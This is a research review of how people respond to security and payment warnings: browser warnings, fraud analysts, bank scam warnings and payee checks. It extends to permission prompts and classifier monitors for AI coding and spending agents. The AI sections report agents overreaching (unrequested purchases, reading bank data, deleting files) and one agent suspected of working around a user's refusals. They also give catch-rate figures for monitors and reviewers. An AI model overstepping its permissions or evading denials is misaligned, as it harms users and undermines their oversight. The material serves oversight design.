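The gap between the two browsers in the last row suggests that design matters, but some of the gap comes from how repeat visits were counted. Firefox could remember that a user had accepted a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Someone who rejected one site but accepted another and visited it nine times would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome also blocked some important sites outright when their security was in doubt, and the figures exclude those cases.

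Requiring more clicks did little to stop people from bypassing security warnings. Of the Firefox users who made the first two clicks needed to get past a warning, 84% also made the third. People seem to decide once and then click as often as necessary, so adding an "Are you sure?" box to a payment screen probably won't change many decisions.

In *Your Reputation Precedes You*, Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues found that whether Chrome users heeded a malware warning depended partly on their browsing history and the site's reputation. An approver may similarly take a warning about an unknown payee seriously but dismiss one about a supplier the company has paid for years, even though a thief would choose to impersonate that kind of supplier.

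### Fraud analysts and payment approvers

Researchers have done a few experiments with professional payment reviewers. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), fraud analysts decided whether to accept an online retailer's orders when a model's result was inconclusive. A later experiment, *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), compared analysts who saw only the payment data with others who also saw the model's risk score or an explanation of it. The score made analysts faster and cut the share of payments they escalated by 63%, without making their decisions better or worse overall. The explanations didn't help and gave analysts more to read.

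Faster decisions of the same quality would let a team review more payments. But the analysts relied on the model to some extent, and an average over all payments can hide how well they decide when the model is wrong. Neither experiment varied the number of alerts, so neither shows whether analysts become less accurate as their queue grows.

People in the industry believe that frequent alerts weaken human approval of payments. A blog post from the trade body UK Finance states that a decision made after dozens of alerts is rarely of the same quality as one made after hundreds, but it gives no data. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud on instant-payment networks, uses assumed, not measured, figures for analysts' accuracy. Its simulated analysts stop 85% of the flagged payments in which a thief has taken over an account, but only 55% of those in which the victim has been tricked into paying.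 These percentages vary with the type of fraud but not with the number of alerts an analyst has already seen.

The prevalence effect is the finding most likely to carry over to payment approval. It appears with letters, luggage and medical scans, and among professionals as well as students. It also appears when people compare a face with a photo ID, and professional security staff are no less susceptible. Comparing a payment with an invoice is more like that task than like searching an X-ray. However, Caruso and colleagues note that in one face-matching experiment the effect appeared only when people learned after each answer whether they had been right. Payment approvers often get no such feedback, or get it weeks later when a supplier complains.

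Habituation probably carries over to quick confirmations on a phone, which closely resemble the app warnings. Its effect on an accountant who has the invoice open and may have to answer for a mistake is harder to predict, because nobody in these experiments risked losing real money or a job. The hospital results on alert volume are the least certain to apply, since they compare clinicians with one another and measure acceptance instead of accuracy.

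*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research on computer-security teams, suggests measuring how far analysts' accuracy falls over a shift. A bank could do this fairly easily by randomly giving some analysts 20 alerts a day and others 60, planting the same known frauds in both queues, and comparing how many each group stops in the first and last hours.

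## Warnings shown to bank customers before a transfer

Some frauds pass every approval step because the victim approves the payment. In *authorised push payment* (APP) fraud, a scammer persuades someone to send money, perhaps for a laptop that doesn't exist or to a "safe account" supposedly set up by the bank. Asking the payer to confirm again achieves little unless the request contains new information. Banks therefore check whether the payee's name matches the account, and warn customers when a payment might be a scam.

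British victims lost £316 million to authorised push payment (APP) fraud in the first half of 2026, 22% more than a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Purchase scams made up about 69% of the 138,345 cases but cost £66 million, or roughly £690 each. Investment scams cost £126.3 million. Losses from payments that the account holder hadn't authorised fell slightly, to £343.5 million.

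### Checking the payee's name

In the United Kingdom, the name check is called *Confirmation of Payee*. When a customer adds a payee, their bank sends the name, account number and sort code (which identifies the bank and branch) to the payee's bank. That bank checks that the account is open and compares the name with its records, as the payments company Fire explains in *Three months of Confirmation of Payee*.

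The European Union's version, *Verification of Payee*, compares the name with an IBAN (international bank account number). Banks in the euro area have had to offer it since 9 October 2025. Some banks elsewhere in the EU are joining later. For example, Poland's PKO BP announced in *Safer euro payments* (2026) that it would start answering verification requests for euro payments in September 2026.

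There are four possible answers:

| Answer | Typical reason | What the payer sees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Match | The name fits the account | Confirmation |
| Close match | A typing error, a different word order or a missing "GmbH" | The account holder's full name |
| No match | The account is in another name | A warning to check the details |
| Check unavailable | The payee's bank doesn't offer the check or didn't answer in time | A notice that the bank couldn't check the name |

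The payer can normally go ahead after any of these, so a mismatch is a soft block.

The name check is most useful when a thief changes the account number on a real supplier's invoice. The payer enters the supplier's name, and the bank finds that the account belongs to someone else. The check doesn't help if the scammer's account is in the name the victim was given, which is easy to arrange in a sale between strangers. A scammer can also explain a mismatch in advance, for instance by saying that an accountant collects the money.

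QIB UK's customer guide *Confirmation of Payee* says the service checks only new payees and never the amount. Like other new-payee rules, it therefore gives no warning about payments to existing payees.

Pay.UK, which runs the British name-checking service, reports in *Shaping payments in Australia* that the service handles over 65 million checks a month and covers more than 99% of transfers on Faster Payments, the UK's instant network. Since the service launched, claims about money sent to the wrong account have fallen 59% as a share of payments, and losses from some types of fraud have fallen by 20% to 40%. These are before-and-after comparisons, and banks introduced other measures against fraud over the same years, so the fall in wrong-account claims is easier to attribute to the name check than the fall in fraud losses.

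### How often a mismatch means fraud

Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, runs one of the European services. Its *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service* reports 57.4 million requests between October 2025 and February 2026, but not how many returned a mismatch.

In a February 2026 survey reported on the same page, 68% of people in Latvia had noticed the name check, and half of these said that a mismatch alert had helped prevent an incorrect transfer. If each person who noticed the check had made 20 to 40 transfers since October, a mismatch rate of roughly 1.7% to 3.4% would be enough for half of them to have seen at least one alert.

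A rate of this size would make nearly all mismatches false alarms about fraud. Fraud affects about 1 in 10,000 payments of all kinds in Ireland, according to Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026). Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 checked payments are fraudulent and that the name check flags 60 of them:

| Legitimate payments with a mismatch | Mismatches without fraud | Precision |
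| --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 29,997 | 0.2%, or 1 in 501 |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.6%, or 1 in 168 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 5.7%, or 1 in 18 |

At the 3% rate, a customer who saw three mismatches a year would see a fraudulent one about once every 167 years. Fraud is probably more common among payments to new payees, but even if it were ten times as common, only about 2% of mismatches would be fraudulent.

The warning is more useful than these figures suggest, because some of the other mismatches reveal a mistyped account number. But a payer who has learned that "no match" usually means a business, such as a plumber, is using a trading name may assume the same when an invoice is forged. A separate "close match" result reduces this problem, because the payer can correct a small difference in the name without seeing the stronger warning. QIB UK also asks businesses to put their account's registered name on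 invoices, which prevents false alarms.

### Eight versions of a banking app

*Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2023) reports the most detailed public test of scam warnings. In the online experiment, 8,958 UK adults each dealt with three payment requests in a simulated banking app: an invoice for a new kitchen, a laptop from a Facebook Marketplace seller, and an overdue tax bill. One of the three was a scam, with clues such as a sender's address that didn't fit the message. Participants could win or lose small sums depending on their decisions.

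The app came in eight versions. Some added text about how much money the payer could lose, and some added prominent buttons for cancelling the payment, saving it for later or calling the bank. Half of the versions were *risk-based*, meaning they asked questions about the payment and showed warnings mainly when it seemed risky.

| Version of the app | Paid the scam | Paid legitimate requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
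| Ordinary | 22% | 57% |
| Ordinary, with text | 18% | 51% |
| Ordinary, with buttons | 10% | 43% |
| Ordinary, with text and buttons | 8% | 37% |
| Risk-based | 23% | 65% |
| Risk-based, with text | 22% | 67% |
| Risk-based, with buttons | 4% | 50% |
| Risk-based, with text and buttons | 6% | 49% |

The buttons made by far the largest difference. The share of people who paid for the fake laptop fell from 33% to 5% with the risk-based app and buttons. The text alone somewhat reduced payments for the laptop but had no clear effect on the tax scam, perhaps because those participants feared the tax authority more than losing money.

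The buttons also led participants to cancel many legitimate payments. Participants gained half the amount of each legitimate payment they made, and lost the full amount if they cancelled one or paid a scam. If all the payments had been equally large, people using the risk-based app with buttons would have done no better on average than those using the ordinary app, because they would have lost as much by cancelling legitimate payments as they saved by avoiding scams. People using the risk-based app without buttons would have done better than both groups, even though that app stopped no additional fraud.

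This scoring is harsh, since someone who cancels a real payment can usually make it later. On the other hand, a third of the requests in the experiment were scams, whereas real customers make thousands of legitimate payments for each fraudulent one. Akesson and colleagues also note that they told participants to expect some fraud, so fewer legitimate payments may be lost in practice. The benefit could be smaller too, because a scammer can call again and persuade the victim to make a payment they had saved for later.

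### Scams that came first, second or third

The order of the requests was random, which gives a small test of repeated exposure. These are the shares of people who paid the scam:

| Version of the app | Scam came first | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 27% | 21% | 18% |
| Ordinary, with text | 19% | 17% | 18% |
| Ordinary, with buttons | 12% | 9% | 8% |
| Risk-based, with buttons | 5% | 5% | 1% |

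The text reduced fraud by eight percentage points when the scam came first and had no effect when it came third. Akesson and colleagues suggest that participants had become desensitised. But people who saw the text did about equally well whether the scam came first, second or third, while those who didn't see it did better the later the scam came, and did about as well as the others when it came third. The text may only have encouraged a caution that the others developed on their own after one or two requests. The change in the text's effect is only borderline significant, with a standard error of about four percentage points.

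Some participants with risk-based apps also received false alarms about legitimate requests. They paid the scam as often as people whose app was always right, and made slightly fewer legitimate payments. They received only three requests, so they had little chance to learn to distrust the warnings. The experiment on app permissions, in which students' caution faded over three weeks, is much better evidence of habituation.

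Axiom Economics' *Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud* (2025), a review for Britain's Payment Systems Regulator, argues that too many warnings could cause fatigue and "muscle memory". It bases this claim on findings from other fields and recommends showing warnings on risky payments and removing them from safe ones.

### Specific wording, questions and delays

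British banks promised better warnings in a voluntary code that took effect in May 2019. The warnings had to be "understandable, clear, impactful, timely and specific", but each bank could decide what that meant, according to Finextra's report on an investigation by Which?, a consumer group. Some banks asked what a payment was for and tailored the warning to the answer, while others showed everyone the same general message. Three researchers at Huddersfield Business School thought warnings without specific instructions were very unlikely to influence anyone.

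*Experimental evidence on Educational Tips and Warnings within a Digital Payment App* (Gulesci, 2024) describes a plan for a trial led from the Central Bank of Ireland. It would divide 3,000 people equally into four groups, which would see an ordinary app, general fraud tips, tips about the particular scam, or a visual warning. The registry entry, last updated in January 2025, contains no results.

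Warnings may also come too late. Axiom Economics notes that by the time people reach the payment screen, they may be committed to the purchase and want to get the payment over with. A warning on the marketplace before the buyer agrees to anything might work better, but the bank doesn't control what the marketplace shows.

Finextra's *Banks' scam warnings failing to stop their customers taking risks* describes a survey in which only 33% of UK adults said they read their bank's fraud warnings before paying. But in Akesson and colleagues' experiment, 89% of those who used the ordinary app said they had read its text and warnings. Both figures are self-reported, but the gap suggests that warnings may be less effective in everyday banking than in an experiment.

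A question is harder to ignore than a warning if the bank acts on the answer. *Future of friction in payments*, an article by the fraud-detection company BioCatch, reports that Santander UK asks customers who are paying for something on Facebook Marketplace whether they have seen the item in person. If they answer no, the bank refuses the transfer. This would probably stop an honest buyer from paying for a laptop they had seen only in photographs, but a buyer whom the scammer has coached to answer yes can still pay.

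Large totals of abandoned payments are limited evidence that warnings work. Over six months, National Australia Bank customers abandoned more than A$195 million of payments after receiving real-time alerts, according to BioCatch's *Scam prevention*. Without a comparison group, it is unclear how many of these payments were scams and how many customers would have cancelled anyway.

Since October 2024, British banks with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud have also been able to hold a transfer for up to 72 hours beyond the usual deadline of the next business day. The delay gives staff time to call the customer and removes the time pressure that many scammers rely on. In the survey that Finextra describes, 75% of adults doubted that such delays were effective, but few of them would have experienced one. The save-for-later button is the closest thing to an experimental test of a delay, although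 payers chose that delay themselves and the experiment didn't separate its effect from that of the other buttons.

### Who pays when the customer ignores a warning

Under the voluntary code, banks could refuse to refund victims who had ignored a warning. Which? accused banks of "shifting responsibility onto customers" in *Banks denying refunds to scam victims who ignore new warnings*. On this view, banks can use warnings as evidence against their customers, much as they can use authentication prompts.

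Since 7 October 2024, UK banks have had to refund up to £85,000 to individuals, very small businesses and charities that lose money to scams through Faster Payments or CHAPS, the same-day system for large transfers. Banks must pay within five business days in all but exceptional cases, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*. The payee's bank then reimburses the payer's bank for half, so it also has a reason to close scammers' accounts. The rules don't cover larger companies, so a large manufacturer couldn't use them to recover money it paid on a forged supplier invoice.

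Under the rules, customers should pay attention to specific warnings from their bank, but ignoring one isn't enough to lose a refund. The bank must prove gross negligence, meaning a very significant degree of carelessness, and it can't use this exception against someone whose vulnerability made them less able to protect themselves. A general message shown before every transfer therefore gives the bank little defence.

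This weakens the argument that warnings mainly shift blame, because a bank that will probably have to refund the victim has good reason to find out which warnings prevent fraud. According to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, banks reimbursed 88% of the losses covered by the rules in the first year, so refusals can't be the norm. For customers outside the rules, a warning may still serve mostly as evidence for the bank.

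The banks object that refunds don't stop fraud, and want technology and telecoms companies to share the cost. Business Quarter reports that 58% of APP cases in the first half of 2026 began on online platforms and 16% on telecoms networks.

The evidence on whether the refund rules reduced fraud is mixed. Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection*, an evaluation for the Payment Systems Regulator, found that losses to authorised push payment (APP) fraud over Faster Payments fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. But Seers reported for Reuters that, by the banks' count, APP losses rose 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million.

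The two counts differ partly because UK Finance includes international payments and larger companies. In its response to the evaluation, UK Finance also argued that counting scams by the date of payment gives an incomplete picture. Victims of investment scams, for example, may not realise for months that they have been cheated. Neither count separates the effect of warnings from that of refunds, payment delays or better detection.

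Banks returned £205.7 million to APP victims in the first half of 2026, or 65% of losses, which left victims about £110 million short. The 65% is below UK Finance's 88% figure partly because the lower figure includes losses that the rules don't cover.

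## Permission prompts in AI coding agents

A programmer working with an AI coding agent may have to answer dozens of permission requests a day, while most bank customers see a scam warning only occasionally. Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, write software by editing files and running commands, often on the user's own computer. Anthropic says Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Because the makers of these tools can record how users respond to each request, much of the field evidence on how people approve an AI agent's actions comes from coding agents.

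### Allow once, allow always or deny

In its original default setting, Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask before changing one or running most commands. Users of coding agents can typically allow an action once, deny it, or allow every action of that kind from then on, much as a bank customer can add a payee to a trusted list.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a permission prompt from Codex, which a user had asked to replace one word in a file. Codex proposed a chain of commands that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. One possible answer was "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i". Because `sed -i` is a general command for editing files, a user who chose that answer to fix one word would also approve later edits to other files.

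In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of these rules allowed any program written in a language such as Python to run, which is almost as broad as allowing every command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

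### Approval rates and catch rates

Claude Code's users approve 97% of the prompts they see. An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Anthropic thinks many users approve prompts by reflex, but a high approval rate doesn't prove this, because most requests are for harmless commands.

Suppose a user gets 10,000 requests, of which 20 are dangerous, and rejects 300. The approval rate is 97% whether those 300 include all 20 dangerous requests or none of them. The catch rate, meaning the share of dangerous requests that the user stops, is more useful, as it is for flagged payments.

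Anthropic measured how often people catch a dangerous command in a permission prompt, using 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

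This is unusually direct evidence that people check an agent's requests less carefully as they receive more of them. But testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so most of the problem existed before fatigue could set in.

The later drop may also have several causes. Anthropic doesn't report whether the dangerous prompt's position was random, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start. A long run of harmless requests could have made a dangerous one seem unlikely, which is closer to the prevalence effect than to fatigue. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, still treats a decline in review over a session as a hypothesis to test.

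The testers had no code of their own to lose, so developers may be more careful in their own projects. Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Plans may need correcting more often than single commands, but they are also easier to judge, and users see fewer of them.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Users who had run fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

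Anthropic concludes that people shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but interruptions are a poor measure of safety because people most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). The most experienced users are also an unusual group. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published in February 2026 had averaged about five a day.

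### What went wrong in 290 reports

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, such as a wiped drive, and the rest described weaknesses in the tools or demonstrated attacks.

Problems with user review were a cause in 105 reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't contain enough information for the user to make a decision, and a few reports involved both problems. For instance, approving a request to run "python3 setup.py" allows whatever code is in that file to run, even though the request looks routine. Reading the prompt more carefully wouldn't show the user what the code does, just as reading Flexcube's warning couldn't show Citibank employees that $900 million was about to leave the bank.

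These counts don't show how risky auto-approval is, because nobody knows how many auto-approved sessions went well. Harmful commands that were stopped at a prompt are also rarely reported publicly. The model's mistakes contributed to the incidents in 168 reports, and weak safeguards in the surrounding software contributed to those in 218, so better review by users would address only part of the problem.

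Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. The agent can also see and undo the changes each command made. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 test tasks with hidden destructive side effects. The changes in the other three stayed in the staging area, where a user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, the system required fewer user decisions than the ordinary setup and had the same 99% success rate.

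### What developers say they do

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" because the requests were so similar. Another said that, with three hours to deliver some work, they read nothing and only tested the result. Most respondents (76.6%) said they check more carefully when an agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges. They also consider whether they can undo an action, so Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should show whether it is reversible.

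The sample came from professional contacts and social media, and people tend to overstate how careful they are. The share who say they read carefully (47.7%) is hard to reconcile with the 13.6% catch rate in Anthropic's test, but these were different people, and someone can read a command without recognising the danger.

Salerno and colleagues also warn software makers not to treat repeated approvals as a preference. A system that learned from past clicks could stop asking because a tired user kept approving. Denials can be ambiguous too. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee suspected it had found a way around the refusals. A payment agent could similarly respond to a rejected $12,000 payment by proposing two of $6,000, unless the rejection covers the purchase as well as the transfer.

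### The argument that oversight degrades the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them. As the agent takes over more of the work, its user gets less practice and understands less of what is going on. The user still has to approve a fast stream of actions, and gets tired. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar "irony of automation", in which operators lose the skills they will need if the automated system fails.

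Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever looks confident and is easy to skim, agents will learn to produce more output like that. Reviewers would then find mistakes even harder to spot.

Anthropic's test supports the argument's short-term claim, that attention fades within a session. The long-term claim, that people lose skill over months or years, rests on less direct evidence, such as developers' own accounts and a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. A direct test would follow developers for a year and track how many planted dangerous commands they catch.

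One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for people to judge, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions while a plan is already under way. They propose six groups of remedies:

| Group | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| Friction at important moments | Users record their own view before seeing the agent's |
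| Fewer, better-chosen decisions | Limits within which the agent needn't ask, batch review, automated checks |
| Monitoring of reviewers | Planted errors, records of review time and rejection rates |
| Training | Regular work without AI |
| Scheduling | Breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks |
| Role design | No output targets for reviewers, and no reviewers who gain from approving |

Mitchell and colleagues drew most of these measures from earlier research on automation and human judgement, and didn't test them. Visual search experiments give fairly good support for planting errors, though mainly for catching the type of error planted. Coding-agent companies have tested both limits and automated checks. Two monitoring ideas are new: tracking whether reviewers stop asking for more information when the stakes rise, and whether an agent's writing style changes as its user tires.

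### Letting software handle routine actions

Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity identified approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in their responses to a US government consultation on the security of AI agents. Microsoft argued that agents should ask for human review only when actions are higher-impact or uncertain. Google DeepMind researchers expect attackers to tire reviewers on purpose. The companies have a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but evidence from testers and developers supports their concern.

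The simplest way to reduce prompts is a *sandbox*, which limits the files and websites an agent can reach and lets it work freely inside those limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. Anthropic didn't measure whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

In Claude Code's *auto mode*, fixed rules allow harmless actions, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project. A second language model, called a classifier, reviews the rest. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries a safer method or prompts the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. By 12 November 2026, auto mode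 was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, with a few exceptions, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

In Anthropic's test, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and its catch rate didn't fall during long sessions. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so adding their review would have raised the total to just 943.

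In the earlier example of 10,000 requests with 20 dangerous ones, the testers would stop about three and the classifier about 18. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions in an earlier test, so it would also block about 40 safe ones here. If a person then reviewed only the 58 blocked actions, nearly a third would be dangerous. The reviewer's job would be far easier because dangerous actions would no longer be rare, but two dangerous actions would go through without anyone seeing them.

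The other evidence for auto mode is weaker:

- When Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, it missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.
- Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested, against 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.
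- In an outside evaluation, attackers hid malicious instructions in content that Claude read. None of 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded with permission checks off, so auto mode had almost nothing left to prevent.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined from the 52 real cases, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A payment agent would face the same difficulty. For example, the instruction "Pay this month's suppliers" leaves unclear whether the agent may pay an invoice that the company is disputing.

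The software developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he points out that 11% of dangerous commands still got through and asks for more independent confirmation.

Cursor, another coding tool, uses a similar classifier. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. They don't compare its catch rate with human reviewers'. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a controlled experiment that compares individual prompts, automated review and rules set in advance.

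Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its results suggest that this review should be a separate, deliberate check, because testers usually approved a dangerous command when it appeared among routine prompts.

### Where payments differ

Programmers can usually undo an agent's mistakes. They can run the code to see whether it works, compare it with an earlier version and restore that version. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions through its programming interface were irreversible. But harmful actions are harder to reverse than ordinary ones. Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues knew whether users could recover from the harm, 40% involved at least some permanent loss.

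A payment on an instant network is usually final, so letting an agent act and stepping in later is much riskier than it is with code. The best equivalent of a staging area is a queue of prepared payments, like SAP's payment proposal, which a person can correct before any money moves. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work in finance may take considerable effort, while software is easier to test.

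The stakes of a payment are easier to see than those of a shell command. A payment has an amount and a payee, so a company can set a threshold, such as $10,000, or compare the request with an invoice. A shell command has no comparable figure, and even a short one can erase a drive. Payment approvers should therefore do better than Anthropic's testers if the screen shows them what they need, but a single missed error can also cost far more than an afternoon spent restoring files.

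## An experiment: 113 people supervise an AI agent that can spend

Anthropic's testers may have approved dangerous commands partly because commands are hard to read. Ting Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* used requests that are easy to understand, such as "Add $12 travel insurance to your trip". In August 2026, 113 US adults from outside the software industry supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Some reviewed every action themselves, some let a model screen the actions first, and some set rules in advance.

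### Eighteen actions, seven of them unrequested

The agent sorted the user's inbox and calendar in the morning, arranged a trip to the airport in the afternoon and finished the travel plans in the evening. The user's tasks required 11 of its 18 actions, such as booking a $35 airport ride. The other seven were *overreach*, actions that went beyond those tasks. For example, the agent tried to buy travel insurance and a $25 airport lounge pass, and to read the user's bank transactions.

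Every participant saw the same descriptions of the actions, including any amount or recipient. The three groups differed in how they gave permission:

- Approve everything (34 people): the agent asked before each action.
- Model screening (44 people): a language model had compared each action with the user's task beforehand. It let eight actions run and sent the other ten to the user, including all seven overreach actions.
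- Rules (35 people): before the day began, users chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Five harmless actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

### The rules group blocked the least

| | Approve everything | Model screening | Rules |
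| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Share of prompts that concerned overreach | 39% | 70% | 52% |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Time spent on decisions, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjusting for differences between actions and for their order, Yan estimates that the rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved everything (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), and 14.5 points less than the model-screening group (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically significant after a correction for testing several comparisons. So there is good evidence that these rules protected people less than approving everything did, but only suggestive evidence that they protected people less than the model did.

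The people who had to approve every action still let through 94% of the actions their tasks required, so they weren't just refusing more requests of every kind.

Rules cut the number of prompts but saved little time. Participants took about 31 seconds to set them and then spent about 98 seconds answering prompts. The total was about 13 seconds shorter than for people who approved everything, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yan expects the savings to grow with longer use, because people would set their rules only once.

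The software initially assigned people to groups at random, but that left only 16 in the rules group after exclusions. Yan then recruited more people for that group alone, so 19 of its 35 members weren't randomly assigned. This doesn't seem to explain the result, because the gap between the rules group and those who approved everything was larger among the 94 people from the initial sample, at 25.0 points (9.8 to 40.2).

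### Who bought the insurance

These are the shares of prompts that people approved for each overreach action:

| Unrequested action | Approve everything | Model screening | Rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Buy travel insurance for $12 | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a lounge pass for $25 | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
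| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The last column is somewhat misleading because people in the rules group saw a prompt only if they had chosen "ask me first" for that kind of action. Someone who had chosen "never" for spending didn't see the insurance prompt but would probably have refused it. The people who did see it may therefore have been more willing to buy.

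This accounts for only part of the gap. Even counting the actions that rules blocked or allowed automatically, 148 of the agent's 245 attempted overreach actions in the rules group ran. That is 60%, well above the 40% and 46% in the other groups. At least 19 of the 35 people in the rules group (54%) bought the insurance, and at least 19 bought the lounge pass.

Not every approval was a mistake. Nearly everyone let the agent call the airport, which suggests they found the call useful even though it counted as overreach. Without that action, the share of overreach blocked would be 68% for people who reviewed every action, 60% with model screening and about 45% with rules, so the groups would stay in the same order. Some people may also have wanted the insurance. They weren't spending real money, so they had little reason to refuse a cheap extra.

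Yan was the study's only author and decided which actions counted as overreach. Registering the study plan in advance makes it harder to choose favourable analyses afterwards, but another team should repeat the experiment with its own tasks.

### "Ask me first" leaves the decision open

Participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, and 16 of the 35 chose it for all four categories. For the other 26 rules, participants decided in advance, choosing "never" for 16 and letting the agent act automatically for ten.

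As a result, 199 of the 245 overreach actions came back to users as prompts, and users approved 133 of them. The rules automatically allowed another 15 and blocked the remaining 31. So users had personally approved 90% of the 148 overreach actions that ran. All but two people in the group approved at least one.

Many participants approved actions they had earlier said they didn't want. Before the simulated day, participants answered questions such as whether an assistant should buy an optional add-on they hadn't requested. In the rules group, participants received 56 prompts for overreaching actions that they themselves had said the agent should never take, and they approved 24.

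The study doesn't establish why people with rules approved more overreach than people without them. They may have felt that their rules already protected them and treated the prompts as a formality. Another explanation, that people asked to approve everything recognised overreach more easily because they could compare it with many ordinary requests, fits the results poorly. The model-screening group saw the fewest ordinary requests and still approved less overreach than the rules group.

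All three groups reported feeling similarly in control, even though the rules group had blocked the least. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised agents and often ran tests or inspected the output without finding hidden defects. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although the share of defects they found varied widely. A company therefore can't judge an approval screen by asking users whether they feel in control.

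Another study suggests that people like to be asked. In *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026), 15 people judged how far a shopping agent should go without checking. Even when the product suited the buyer, had a normal price and could be returned, they chose "confirm first" in 33 of 63 judgements and "buy automatically" in 26. The group was small and included two of the researchers, but its preference for confirmation matches that of Yan's participants.

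### Would narrower rules have worked?

A firm rule would have worked well for private information, because the user's tasks never required the agent to read any. If all 35 people had chosen "never" for that category, the group would have blocked 54% of overreach instead of 40%, without stopping any necessary actions. Only ten did, but the others didn't know what the agent would later request.

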